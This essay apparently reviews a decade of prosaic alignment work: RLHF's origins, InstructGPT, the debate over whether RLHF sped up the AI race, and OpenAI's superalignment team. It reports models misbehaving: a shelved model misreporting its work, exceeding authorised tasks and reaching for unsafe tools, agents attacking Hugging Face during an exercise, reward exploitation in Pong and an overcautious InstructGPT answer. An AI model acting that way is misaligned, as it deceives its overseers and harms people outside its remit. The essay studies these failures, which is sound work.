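2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores fit the choices people have made so far.

The reward model predicts choices in the way that Elo ratings predict the results of chess games. It adds up the reward *R* for each clip, and the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

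P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

A clip with a total of 2 should therefore beat a clip with a total of 1 about 73% of the time. Because people make mistakes, the team assumed that a tenth of choices are random, which lowers the figure to 71%.

Christiano and colleagues hid the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks and had people compare short clips of the program's behavior instead. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning that used the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the program learned a good deal on most of them and beat ordinary reinforcement learning at Enduro, a driving game, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human raters came from a single training run, so the measured differences between methods are rough.

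More strikingly, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody knew how to write a reward, in less than an hour with 900 comparisons. Feedback was also cheap. For an Atari game, five hours of labour at the American minimum wage cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25.

The experiments also revealed a weakness in training against a fixed reward model. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and kept the ball in play endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what mattered, and training optimised for that part. The team addressed this by continuing to ask people for comparisons as the behaviour changed.

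### From backflips to InstructGPT

OpenAI moved the method from robots and games to language, beginning with narrow tasks such as summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-3 across a wide range of requests from OpenAI's customers. Like GPT-2, GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word, not to do what a user asked.

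OpenAI hired about forty contractors to write good answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts in the first training set, then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

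The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which also had 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than the full GPT-2, to GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

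The results on toxicity and bias were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but this advantage disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxicity. It showed no improvement on two tests of bias. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

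They also found a milder version of the Pong problem. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. The team suspected this was partly because it had told the contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the researchers acknowledged that they were fitting the model to one particular group's preferences rather than to human values in general.

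The paper defended Christiano's strategy and described its drawback. Working on existing systems shows what works and what fails, and it forces alignment researchers to keep pace with the rest of the field. But it does not directly address the problems that appear only when aligning superhuman systems.

### Was the forecast right?

The most capable AI of late 2026 comes from scaled-up gradient descent, as Christiano thought possible. He deserves only modest credit for the forecast itself, because "more than 10%" includes a wide range of probabilities. He also thought that prosaic AGI, if possible, had a significant chance of producing broadly human-level AI in ten to twenty years, a window that opened only in November 2026.

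He was less accurate about the details. He thought reinforcement learning was most likely to produce superhuman AI, and pictured systems like those that had mastered games, whereas today's leading models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text. Critics of Cotra's report would also count letting a model work longer on each answer as a new approach, though it is hardly a new idea about how intelligence works. But these surprises were a good test of his claim that alignment research depends little on such details. A method that researchers had tried on Pong and simulated robots worked five years later on a very different kind of system, with the same loop of comparisons, reward model and training.

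By 2017 MIRI also thought it more likely that AGI would resemble existing machine learning, and it responded by trying, unsuccessfully, to replace gradient descent. The two sides now shared much of the forecast but chose opposite strategies because they disagreed about whether anyone could align such a system, and a more accurate timeline would not have settled that disagreement.

The case for the bet is weaker because somebody with no interest in AGI would probably have applied RLHF to language models within a few years anyway. Christiano and colleagues cited years of earlier work on learning from human rankings, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that companies commonly adjust their models with human data. Any company selling a chatbot wants it to follow instructions. Whether RLHF's early arrival also sped up the industry is a separate question.

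### How long the methods have lasted

*Have we already lost?* (early 2026), a series of posts reviewing the state of AI safety, gave as one reason for optimism that these methods, which it called empirical or "wing-it style" alignment, had kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected. Models were poor at acting covertly unless prompted to. The chain of thought, or reasoning, that OpenAI's models write out before answering was still fairly honest and useful for monitoring. The series also reported no sign that models were coherently pursuing goals of their own or deliberately sabotaging the companies that made them.

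This is a real result, since Christiano's critics had doubted that patching would work on systems much stronger than those of 2016. But the review acknowledges that the methods may not generalise to later systems, and that the chain of thought may not stay honest. One sceptic argued elsewhere that the next generation of AI might reason in internal numbers instead of words, which would remove much of the evidence that today's optimists rely on. A reader of the series pointed out that good behaviour so far was also consistent with Kokotajlo's prediction in AI 2027, where models begin to scheme against their makers only at a later stage.

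An earlier part of the series was gloomier about the field's more ambitious programmes. It named four, and judged that none had paid off in a massive way:

- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a network performs inside;
- eliciting latent knowledge, which tries to make a model report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer;
- singular learning theory, which uses geometry to explain what networks learn during training;
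- AI scientists that would predict and explain without pursuing goals.

The second of these was the work of the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano went after OpenAI. His theoretical programme has fared much like MIRI's, though it started from neural networks. He put the chance of solving the problem on paper beforehand at one in three, and that has not happened yet either. So far, the practical, low-effort part of prosaic alignment is the part that has worked.

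Another researcher who surveyed the field in early 2026 guessed that it had done 10–20% of the necessary work, after 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of effort. For comparison, the researcher estimated that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that the rocketry that led to the Moon landings took about 3.5 million. Chatbots produced most of these estimates, so they deserve little weight. The researcher's reasoning is more useful. This person had become less worried over five years, mainly because of how language models turned out to behave, but still doubted that the field would finish before superintelligence arrived.

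### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The most important evidence against complacency came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use outside tools even when doing so could be unsafe.

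Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. The over-cautious answer about the pumpkin came from a similar problem, in which training that rewards one good quality makes another worse. In 2022 the result was an unhelpful answer, but a model that can use software on its own can do damage when it exceeds its instructions.

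OpenAI has not explained the cause. One possible cause is that people who judge a long task mainly by its final report sometimes reward reports that make the work look better than it was. Christiano listed this kind of problem in 2019, when he said he would watch whether systems came to know things their overseers did not, and whether training then exploited that gap.

The episode supports Christiano's strategy in one way, because tests on a real system found the fault and the company acted on it before release. It also shows that alignment does not automatically improve with capability, even at a company with years of practice at RLHF. The press accounts all relay one newspaper's report of OpenAI's own tests and give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse the model was. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI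 planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so the setback was short, but the release does not prove that the company resolved the trade-off.

OpenAI's internal agents had already caused worse trouble that summer. Asianet Newsable reports that hundreds of them launched an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity exercise. According to Digital Trends, they were trying to complete their assignment, so the attack was not evidence of a secret long-term goal. But it does weaken the reassurance that *Have we already lost?* offered that spring, because agents that pursue an assigned task past its limits can do serious harm without having goals of their own.

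### What agent foundations contributed

Companies do not visibly use MIRI's formal work to build or test their leading models, so Dewey's 10% looks about right, or perhaps a little high. MIRI had expected its results to be useful whatever design AGI took, but so far they have not been useful for existing systems.

The group influenced others more by describing problems than by solving them. Dewey noted that university researchers had taken up some of its topics outside its formal work, including how to build a system that lets people correct it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made aligning AI with human values a central theme of his work. Dewey thought MIRI's research on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, though few philosophers had adopted it.

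Some of the failures that MIRI's side considered predictable in the 2017 discussion have also appeared. One was that a system's training goal might match its designers' intentions while the system is weak but diverge from them as it grows stronger. Rewarding persistence may be an example, since it makes a weak model more useful and a strong one more likely to overstep. Another was that a system might have an incentive to mislead its programmers, and GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports are a mild version of this. But MIRI didn't need theorems to make these predictions, and the evidence for them came from the kind of testing that Christiano recommended.

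### The disagreement about stronger systems

Neither side's main prediction has been fairly tested. MIRI's prediction was about machines smarter than the people overseeing them, and OpenAI's own figures for research tasks suggest that today's agents are not yet that capable. Christiano hoped for methods that would keep working for such machines, but RLHF as OpenAI practised it in 2022 relied on people who could judge the answers.

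Ten years of fairly good behaviour is some evidence for Christiano's view, though less than it may seem. Suppose his view implied a 90% chance that practical methods would still mostly work on the models of early 2026, and MIRI's implied 60%, because MIRI expected the worst failures to come later. Someone who started with 50% on each view would now put 60% on Christiano's. The summer's incidents and GPT-6.1 Astra would lower that figure.

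In 2019, Christiano said he would change his mind if an AI behaved well to gain people's trust while planning to betray them later, despite modest efforts to prevent this. A model that misreports its work falls well short of that. Still, in November 2026 he expressed far more alarm than one would expect from his earlier figure of 10%.

In 2016 he had also considered the possibility that MIRI was right and nobody could align a prosaic AGI. He thought people would then need to know early so that they could coordinate to avoid disaster, and he doubted that AI researchers would seriously consider another approach without strong evidence. MIRI now campaigns for a halt, but it has not produced a demonstration that would convince most of the field.

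The closest thing to a test would be a system whose work people cannot check. OpenAI could tell that GPT-6.1 Astra's reports were false because its staff could compare them with what the model had done. Research on eliciting latent knowledge was meant for cases where nobody can make that comparison, but it has not yet produced a method that companies can rely on.

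## Did work on human feedback speed up the AI race?

In early 2023 some people in AI safety argued that RLHF had done more harm than good. Their reasoning was that safety researchers had developed RLHF, which made language models pleasant enough to sell, and that OpenAI had used it to build ChatGPT, which started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. In their view, safety researchers who wanted more time before powerful AI arrived had helped to bring it sooner.

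In January, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. He mostly blamed RLHF, because he thought little else separated ChatGPT from GPT-3.

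### Christiano's defence

Christiano expected the simple version of RLHF to run into trouble. The consequences of an AI system's actions are hard to judge, and a system might behave well until it could overpower its overseers, which would leave no time to correct it. He hoped to solve these problems with more elaborate methods, such as AI systems that help the human judges. But before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. He used RLHF to get them past that objection. He considered using feedback generated by a program, but his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

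He still thought the simple version had been worth building early, because few people will worry about a problem that RLHF cannot fix if nobody has tried RLHF. Researchers learn more about failures by building a system than by arguing about what might go wrong. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, need the same ingredients. Practical experience also shows which plans are too complicated to work, and he thought Yudkowsky often judged this without such experience.

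Christiano responded to the charge that RLHF sped up AI by arguing that it made little difference to companies' revenue at the time. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, he argued, and other crude methods could fix many of the obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought that the more money it could make, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it.

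He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to lobbying against a simpler tax system so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He argued that the delay might not last, because if people underestimate AI for longer, they will invest faster once they notice its abilities, and the change will be more abrupt. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous level, so he preferred to approach that level gradually.

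Other critics said that RLHF hides bad behaviour without removing its cause. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without it, or with deliberately weak judges, and so produce realistic failures to study. He doubted that companies without RLHF would look for deeper solutions, and thought they would more likely patch the same faults some other way.

He did not defend all research on RLHF. He warned that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and that a project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure. He was most interested in failures too rare to appear in training, questions whose answers people cannot easily check, and cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. Much of the work that makes chatbots more agreeable would not meet that standard. He also accepted that if training on human judgements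 cannot work at all for powerful systems, most of the benefits he claimed are not real.

In the comments, Christiano said the argument against his work he found most compelling was that the methods he hoped to build on top of RLHF mostly did not work well with GPT-3, and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected interesting results from models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods that suit small models. He had also planned to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of its successor by the end of that year, both about 2.5 times too optimistic. The case for starting early thus rested partly on a wrong forecast of when the next step would become possible.

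### Would cruder methods have done as well?

The best test available in early 2023 compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the first to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and the second with reinforcement learning, the method it had used for InstructGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. He credited ChatGPT's success to its free and convenient chat window, and to how few people had noticed the progress since GPT-3.

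Users disagreed about how much reinforcement learning improved the models. One who worked with them most days saw the big improvement between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, before reinforcement learning was used. Another had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on its first day. Those two models may also have differed in their underlying training data, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the difference between them. Even text-davinci-002 learned from human ratings, so a small gap between it and ChatGPT suggests that reinforcement learning was unnecessary but doesn't show that human feedback was.

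The critic thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, provided a better test in February 2023. It behaved so badly towards users that he called it economically unviable, and outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, because two models trained without RLHF, text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA chatbot from early 2022, did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did.

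A third participant suggested that RLHF helps only a little to produce good answers but more to prevent bad ones. This view fits the evidence best. It also somewhat supports the critic, because a large company may decide whether to launch a chatbot mainly by how embarrassing its worst answers are.

### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would have built ChatGPT or something equally good without him.

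The critic was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety. He thought Schulman would have left RLHF alone if someone had argued forcefully to him that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this, since Schulman wanted to make useful things. The critic wanted to see RLHF teams at companies that Christiano and his colleagues had not influenced, and said that apart from Anthropic there had been none before ChatGPT. He counted a year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but the gap was almost two and a half years, which helps his argument.

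Another critic argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters a great deal in science, even if others would have done it later. He is right, but this applies equally to the harm. If his work made RLHF arrive a year early, it gave companies an extra year to sell products that used it, as well as giving safety researchers an extra year to study it.

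The remaining objection is that if companies were going to train their models on human feedback anyway, safety researchers should have studied the failures that remain after that training. One defender replied that a decade earlier people had despaired of ever writing human values into a reward function, so it was already progress that everybody now took RLHF for granted.

### Anthropic holds back its chatbot

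Amodei, Christiano's former manager, left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that the company had about fifty people when it finished training a chatbot, named Claude, in the summer of 2022. Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He knew that releasing it could make Anthropic rich and famous, but he feared starting a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems, so the company kept testing it internally. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) describes employees debating the release on Slack, some of whom worried that other companies would rush out their own chatbots with less testing.

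OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, about three months after Amodei's decision, and the race began anyway. Anthropic introduced Claude publicly in March 2023, after partners including Notion and Quora had tested it for months.

So at least one other company could have launched such a chatbot in 2022. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, the public would probably have discovered within months what these models could do. Christiano guessed that this would have happened at the latest with GPT-4, which came out the same month as Claude. But Anthropic's example is weak evidence about whether RLHF would have existed without safety researchers, because the people who built Claude had brought their experience from OpenAI. The critic left Anthropic out of his count for this reason.

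The episode also suggests that one company's restraint can achieve little. If releasing Claude that summer would have set off the same rush, Anthropic delayed the rush by about three months, and it may have achieved even less. In another online discussion, one participant suspected, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI's employees had learned what Claude could do, and that ChatGPT owed a lot to somebody having seen or heard about a demonstration. If so, Anthropic helped start the race by building Claude, even though it did not release it. Someone else replied that Anthropic could have put pressure on OpenAI and still have shown real restraint.

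Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected waiting had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo thought the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. NDTV reports that Amodei later gave the same reason on a podcast and called the situation a "one-time overhang", since only a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. Singh writes that Anthropic's founders have told investors they would make one decision again, apparently this one. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Amodei defended the company's record partly by pointing out that it had held back a later model, Mythos, for four months.

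Amodei has an interest in this account, because many people in AI safety trusted him more for having withheld Claude. His decision in 2022 is better evidence than his later statements. He had supervised the first RLHF project, and he gave up a large commercial advantage because he thought a public chatbot could start a race. This supports the critic's view that the launch itself mattered, and counts against Christiano's suggestion that a similar wake-up was due soon whatever OpenAI did. It does not show how much of the effect came from RLHF.

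### From dollars to weeks

The critic based the $10 billion estimate on a series of rough guesses. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and thought it could vary by about half depending on market conditions and on which products took off. He attributed half of that variation, $50 billion to $125 billion, to products. To account for $10 billion, ChatGPT would need to be responsible for 8% to 20% of the product share, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product to date. After reports that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

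Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable, because similar claims about GPT-3, Google's decisions and everything else would add up to far more than the total. Once he understood how broadly the critic defined investment, he was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

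The answer is so small because, if investment doubles every year, a permanent 2% increase brings each level of investment forward by about a week and a half, and a 5% increase by less than four weeks. AI progress also needs more than money.

Christiano estimated that the ChatGPT release sped up the AI race by one to four weeks overall, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen. The critic thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and so be perhaps three to five times as harmful. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so his estimate for RLHF alone was at least four to eight weeks.

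Christiano's estimate of his own contribution was even smaller. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

The critic worried even more that Microsoft and Google had joined the race, because he considered them less careful than the existing AI companies and expected regulation to be harder with both of them competing. Another commenter replied that large companies often favour rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Perrigo notes that ChatGPT also alerted regulators to the dangers of AI. It helped create the audience for MIRI's warnings in 2023 as well.

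### An illustration

The following numbers are invented to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there was a 30% chance that nobody else would have deployed RLHF within a year, and that in that case the early work brought powerful AI forward by 12 months. The expected acceleration is then 30% × 12, or 3.6 months. The table shows how the expected acceleration changes with each input.

| Chance that nobody else deploys it within a year | 3 months' acceleration | 6 months' acceleration | 12 months' acceleration |
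|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 months | 0.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 30% | 0.9 months | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 60% | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

Halving either input halves the answer. The argument about Schulman concerns the chance, while the arguments about crude substitutes and about investment catching up later concern the number of months. Twelve months is probably much too high, because companies would still have made progress that year without RLHF by buying chips and training larger models. If the chance stays at 30%, Christiano's one to four weeks implies an acceleration of between three weeks and three months.

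The calculation also leaves out the 70% of cases in which someone else deploys RLHF within the year. If the early work brought powerful AI forward by one month in those cases, the total rises from 3.6 months to 4.3.

One announced delay and one hypothetical delay give a sense of scale. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would postpone the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. In December 2022 Christiano guessed that if the risks of AI looked significant but subtle, concern about them would slow development by three to six months. An acceleration of 3.6 months would cancel a delay at the lower end of that range, but a two-week acceleration would hardly matter.

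If alignment researchers would otherwise have had ten years, with every month equally useful, early RLHF would have had to make the remaining work at least 3.1% more productive to make up for losing 3.6 months. If they would have had only three years, it would have had to make that work at least 11% more productive. The same research is therefore harder to justify the sooner one expects powerful AI, although short timelines were one of the reasons for studying existing methods.

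Christiano would set the bar lower, because he thought that bringing the wake-up forward by a week did little harm when so few people were working to reduce the danger in 2018. A gain of 3% is plausible, since much of today's practical alignment work builds on RLHF. But only the benefit of having RLHF sooner counts, and the methods that were supposed to follow it needed larger models anyway. The gain was probably smaller than Christiano had hoped in 2017. If the early work brought RLHF forward by only a few months, the harm was small too.

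Christiano thought a better argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped train language models in the first place. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he helped discover the scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Every company with enough money could see from that work how to proceed. For anyone who blames the safety community for the race, that work is probably a bigger concern than RLHF.

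### Evidence since 2023

Chatbots and the tools built on them have proved to be an enormous business. Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. An extra $10 billion in 2023 is small by comparison, though it may have attracted more money later.

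The investment boom is very weak evidence about whether ChatGPT started the AI race. We should expect huge investment by 2026 if it did, but also if ChatGPT only revealed a few months early what GPT-4 would have revealed anyway.

Anthropic's early funding is slightly more informative. Commercial money arrived quickly after ChatGPT, as the critic would expect, with Amazon committing up to $4 billion in September 2023. Anthropic had raised $580 million in April 2022, before ChatGPT, which was more than the $450 million it raised in May 2023. But $500 million of the 2022 round came from the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, belonged to the effective altruism movement, so the round is weak evidence that ordinary investors were interested before ChatGPT.

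The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic released its Opus 5.5 model to keep pace with OpenAI after Amodei had called for slower releases. This confirms that the race he feared in 2022 is real, but it doesn't show that RLHF began it. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic doesn't show this either, because METR attributes most of it to the use of AI in research. An earlier ChatGPT would have made that faster phase start sooner, but we can't tell how many weeks sooner from the speed of progress in 2026.

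Company records from 2021 and 2022 would be better evidence. They could show whether teams at Google or Meta with no ties to Christiano's circle were already planning to train chatbots on human ratings, and what kept them from launching.

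## OpenAI's four-year superalignment plan

In July 2023, seven months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI announced that RLHF, the method it had used to train the chatbot, would not work for superintelligent AI. RLHF depends on people telling good behaviour from bad. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), people will not be able to do that reliably for systems much smarter than they are. OpenAI therefore formed a team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by July 2027.

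OpenAI used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than AGI. It thought such AI "could arrive this decade" but gave no probability. Because it was very unsure how fast the technology would develop, it prepared for the harder problem of aligning superintelligence rather than AGI. The deadline follows from the forecast, since a company that expected superintelligence in 2060 would have had little reason to promise a solution by 2027.

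### Building the researcher first

OpenAI did not expect its staff to solve the whole problem themselves. They would build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The automated researchers would align a somewhat more capable system, which could help to align the next. OpenAI listed three things it needed before it could trust the first of these researchers:

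1. a way to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, with other AI systems helping to evaluate the answers;
2. a way to check the result, by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious computations inside the network;
3. a test of the whole process, in which the team deliberately trains misaligned models and sees whether its checks catch them.

The plan also relied on an unstated forecast that AI would become good at research early enough to help meet the July 2027 deadline. This made the plan less sensitive to dates than it looks, because slow progress would have delayed both the automated researcher and the danger. The risk was that AI would become hard to control before it became good at alignment.

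OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. In a footnote, OpenAI defined success as a solution with evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities. If the team fell short, OpenAI hoped its findings would still help others plan.

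### Can a weak model teach a strong one?

The team published its best-known result in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023). Nobody could yet study people supervising a superhuman AI, so the researchers had a small language model supervise a much larger one. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, which it sometimes got wrong. Then they trained the larger model on those labels. To estimate the best the larger model could do, they also trained it on correct answers.

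They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

(student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the answers right, and the large one gets 90% when it is trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% when it is trained on the small one's labels, it has recovered half the gap. It would recover none of the gap if it copied the small model's answers exactly, including the mistakes.

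The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about half, with a teacher at GPT-2's level and GPT-4 as the student | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the figure to nearly 80% |
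| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Teaching in several small steps, through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Roughly 10%, and almost never above 20% | Further training without labels |

The students beat their teachers in almost every comparison. Burns and colleagues think this is because a large model has already learned much about the task from its general training, so the teacher only has to draw that knowledge out. But when the gap between student and teacher was wide, a student that trained for too long began to learn its teacher's mistakes, and its accuracy fell before it had seen every example once.

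The weakest result was on predicting people's preferences, the task closest to practice because the reward model does it in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, and called their own improvements proofs of concept.

The researchers also described two ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem. A future AI may find human errors easy to copy because it will know human habits well, whereas a large model has no particular practice at imitating small ones. The large models had also read text by people who could do the test tasks, but no training text contains superhuman answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later mathematical analysis, adds that the student model's results are limited by how well its teacher generalises and how well the teacher's confidence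 matches its accuracy. People judging work they do not understand are likely to do badly on both.

Still, five months into its four-year plan, the team had turned a largely theoretical problem into one that researchers could run experiments on.

### The team breaks up

By the time the paper appeared, the team had already lost one of its leaders. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. He never returned to work at the company. For the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team. They said Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power.

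Sutskever formally left in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its wider research. Leike wrote in public posts that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled for computing power. He still held to the forecast, and in the same posts he urged his former colleagues to "feel the AGI" and to act with the seriousness it called for.

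All of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between budgets. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, while one said it had existed from the start.

One source also said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total then grew fivefold, the promised share would have been 4% of the new total.

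OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment. Its best defence would probably be that it had pledged the computing power to the problem, not only to this team, and had said from the start that other teams would contribute. On the last interpretation of the 20%, most of the computing power would not yet have been due. That defence is harder to accept because OpenAI had just disbanded the team it called its "chief basic research bet", ten months into a four-year plan.

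Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike, thanking him and writing that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. According to Kahn, they wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical approaches to future ones. This strategy was reasonable and close to what Christiano had recommended in 2016. But the 2023 plan existed because OpenAI believed such testing would stop working once models became more capable than their testers. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes partly sympathized with moving the researchers into the main research group, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

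Researchers kept leaving, and the departures that Fortune (2024) listed in August included Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. With Sutskever and Leike, at least five of the December paper's twelve authors had gone within nine months. The complaint about culture has also lasted. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz adds that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction, so his objection does not depend on a belief in early superintelligence.

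### AI systems begin doing alignment research

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman had set that goal in October 2025, along with the goal of building a more capable automated AI researcher by March 2028.

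By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent time for every human working day. Before June the figure had been below one. eWeek warns that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents did very little high-level planning.

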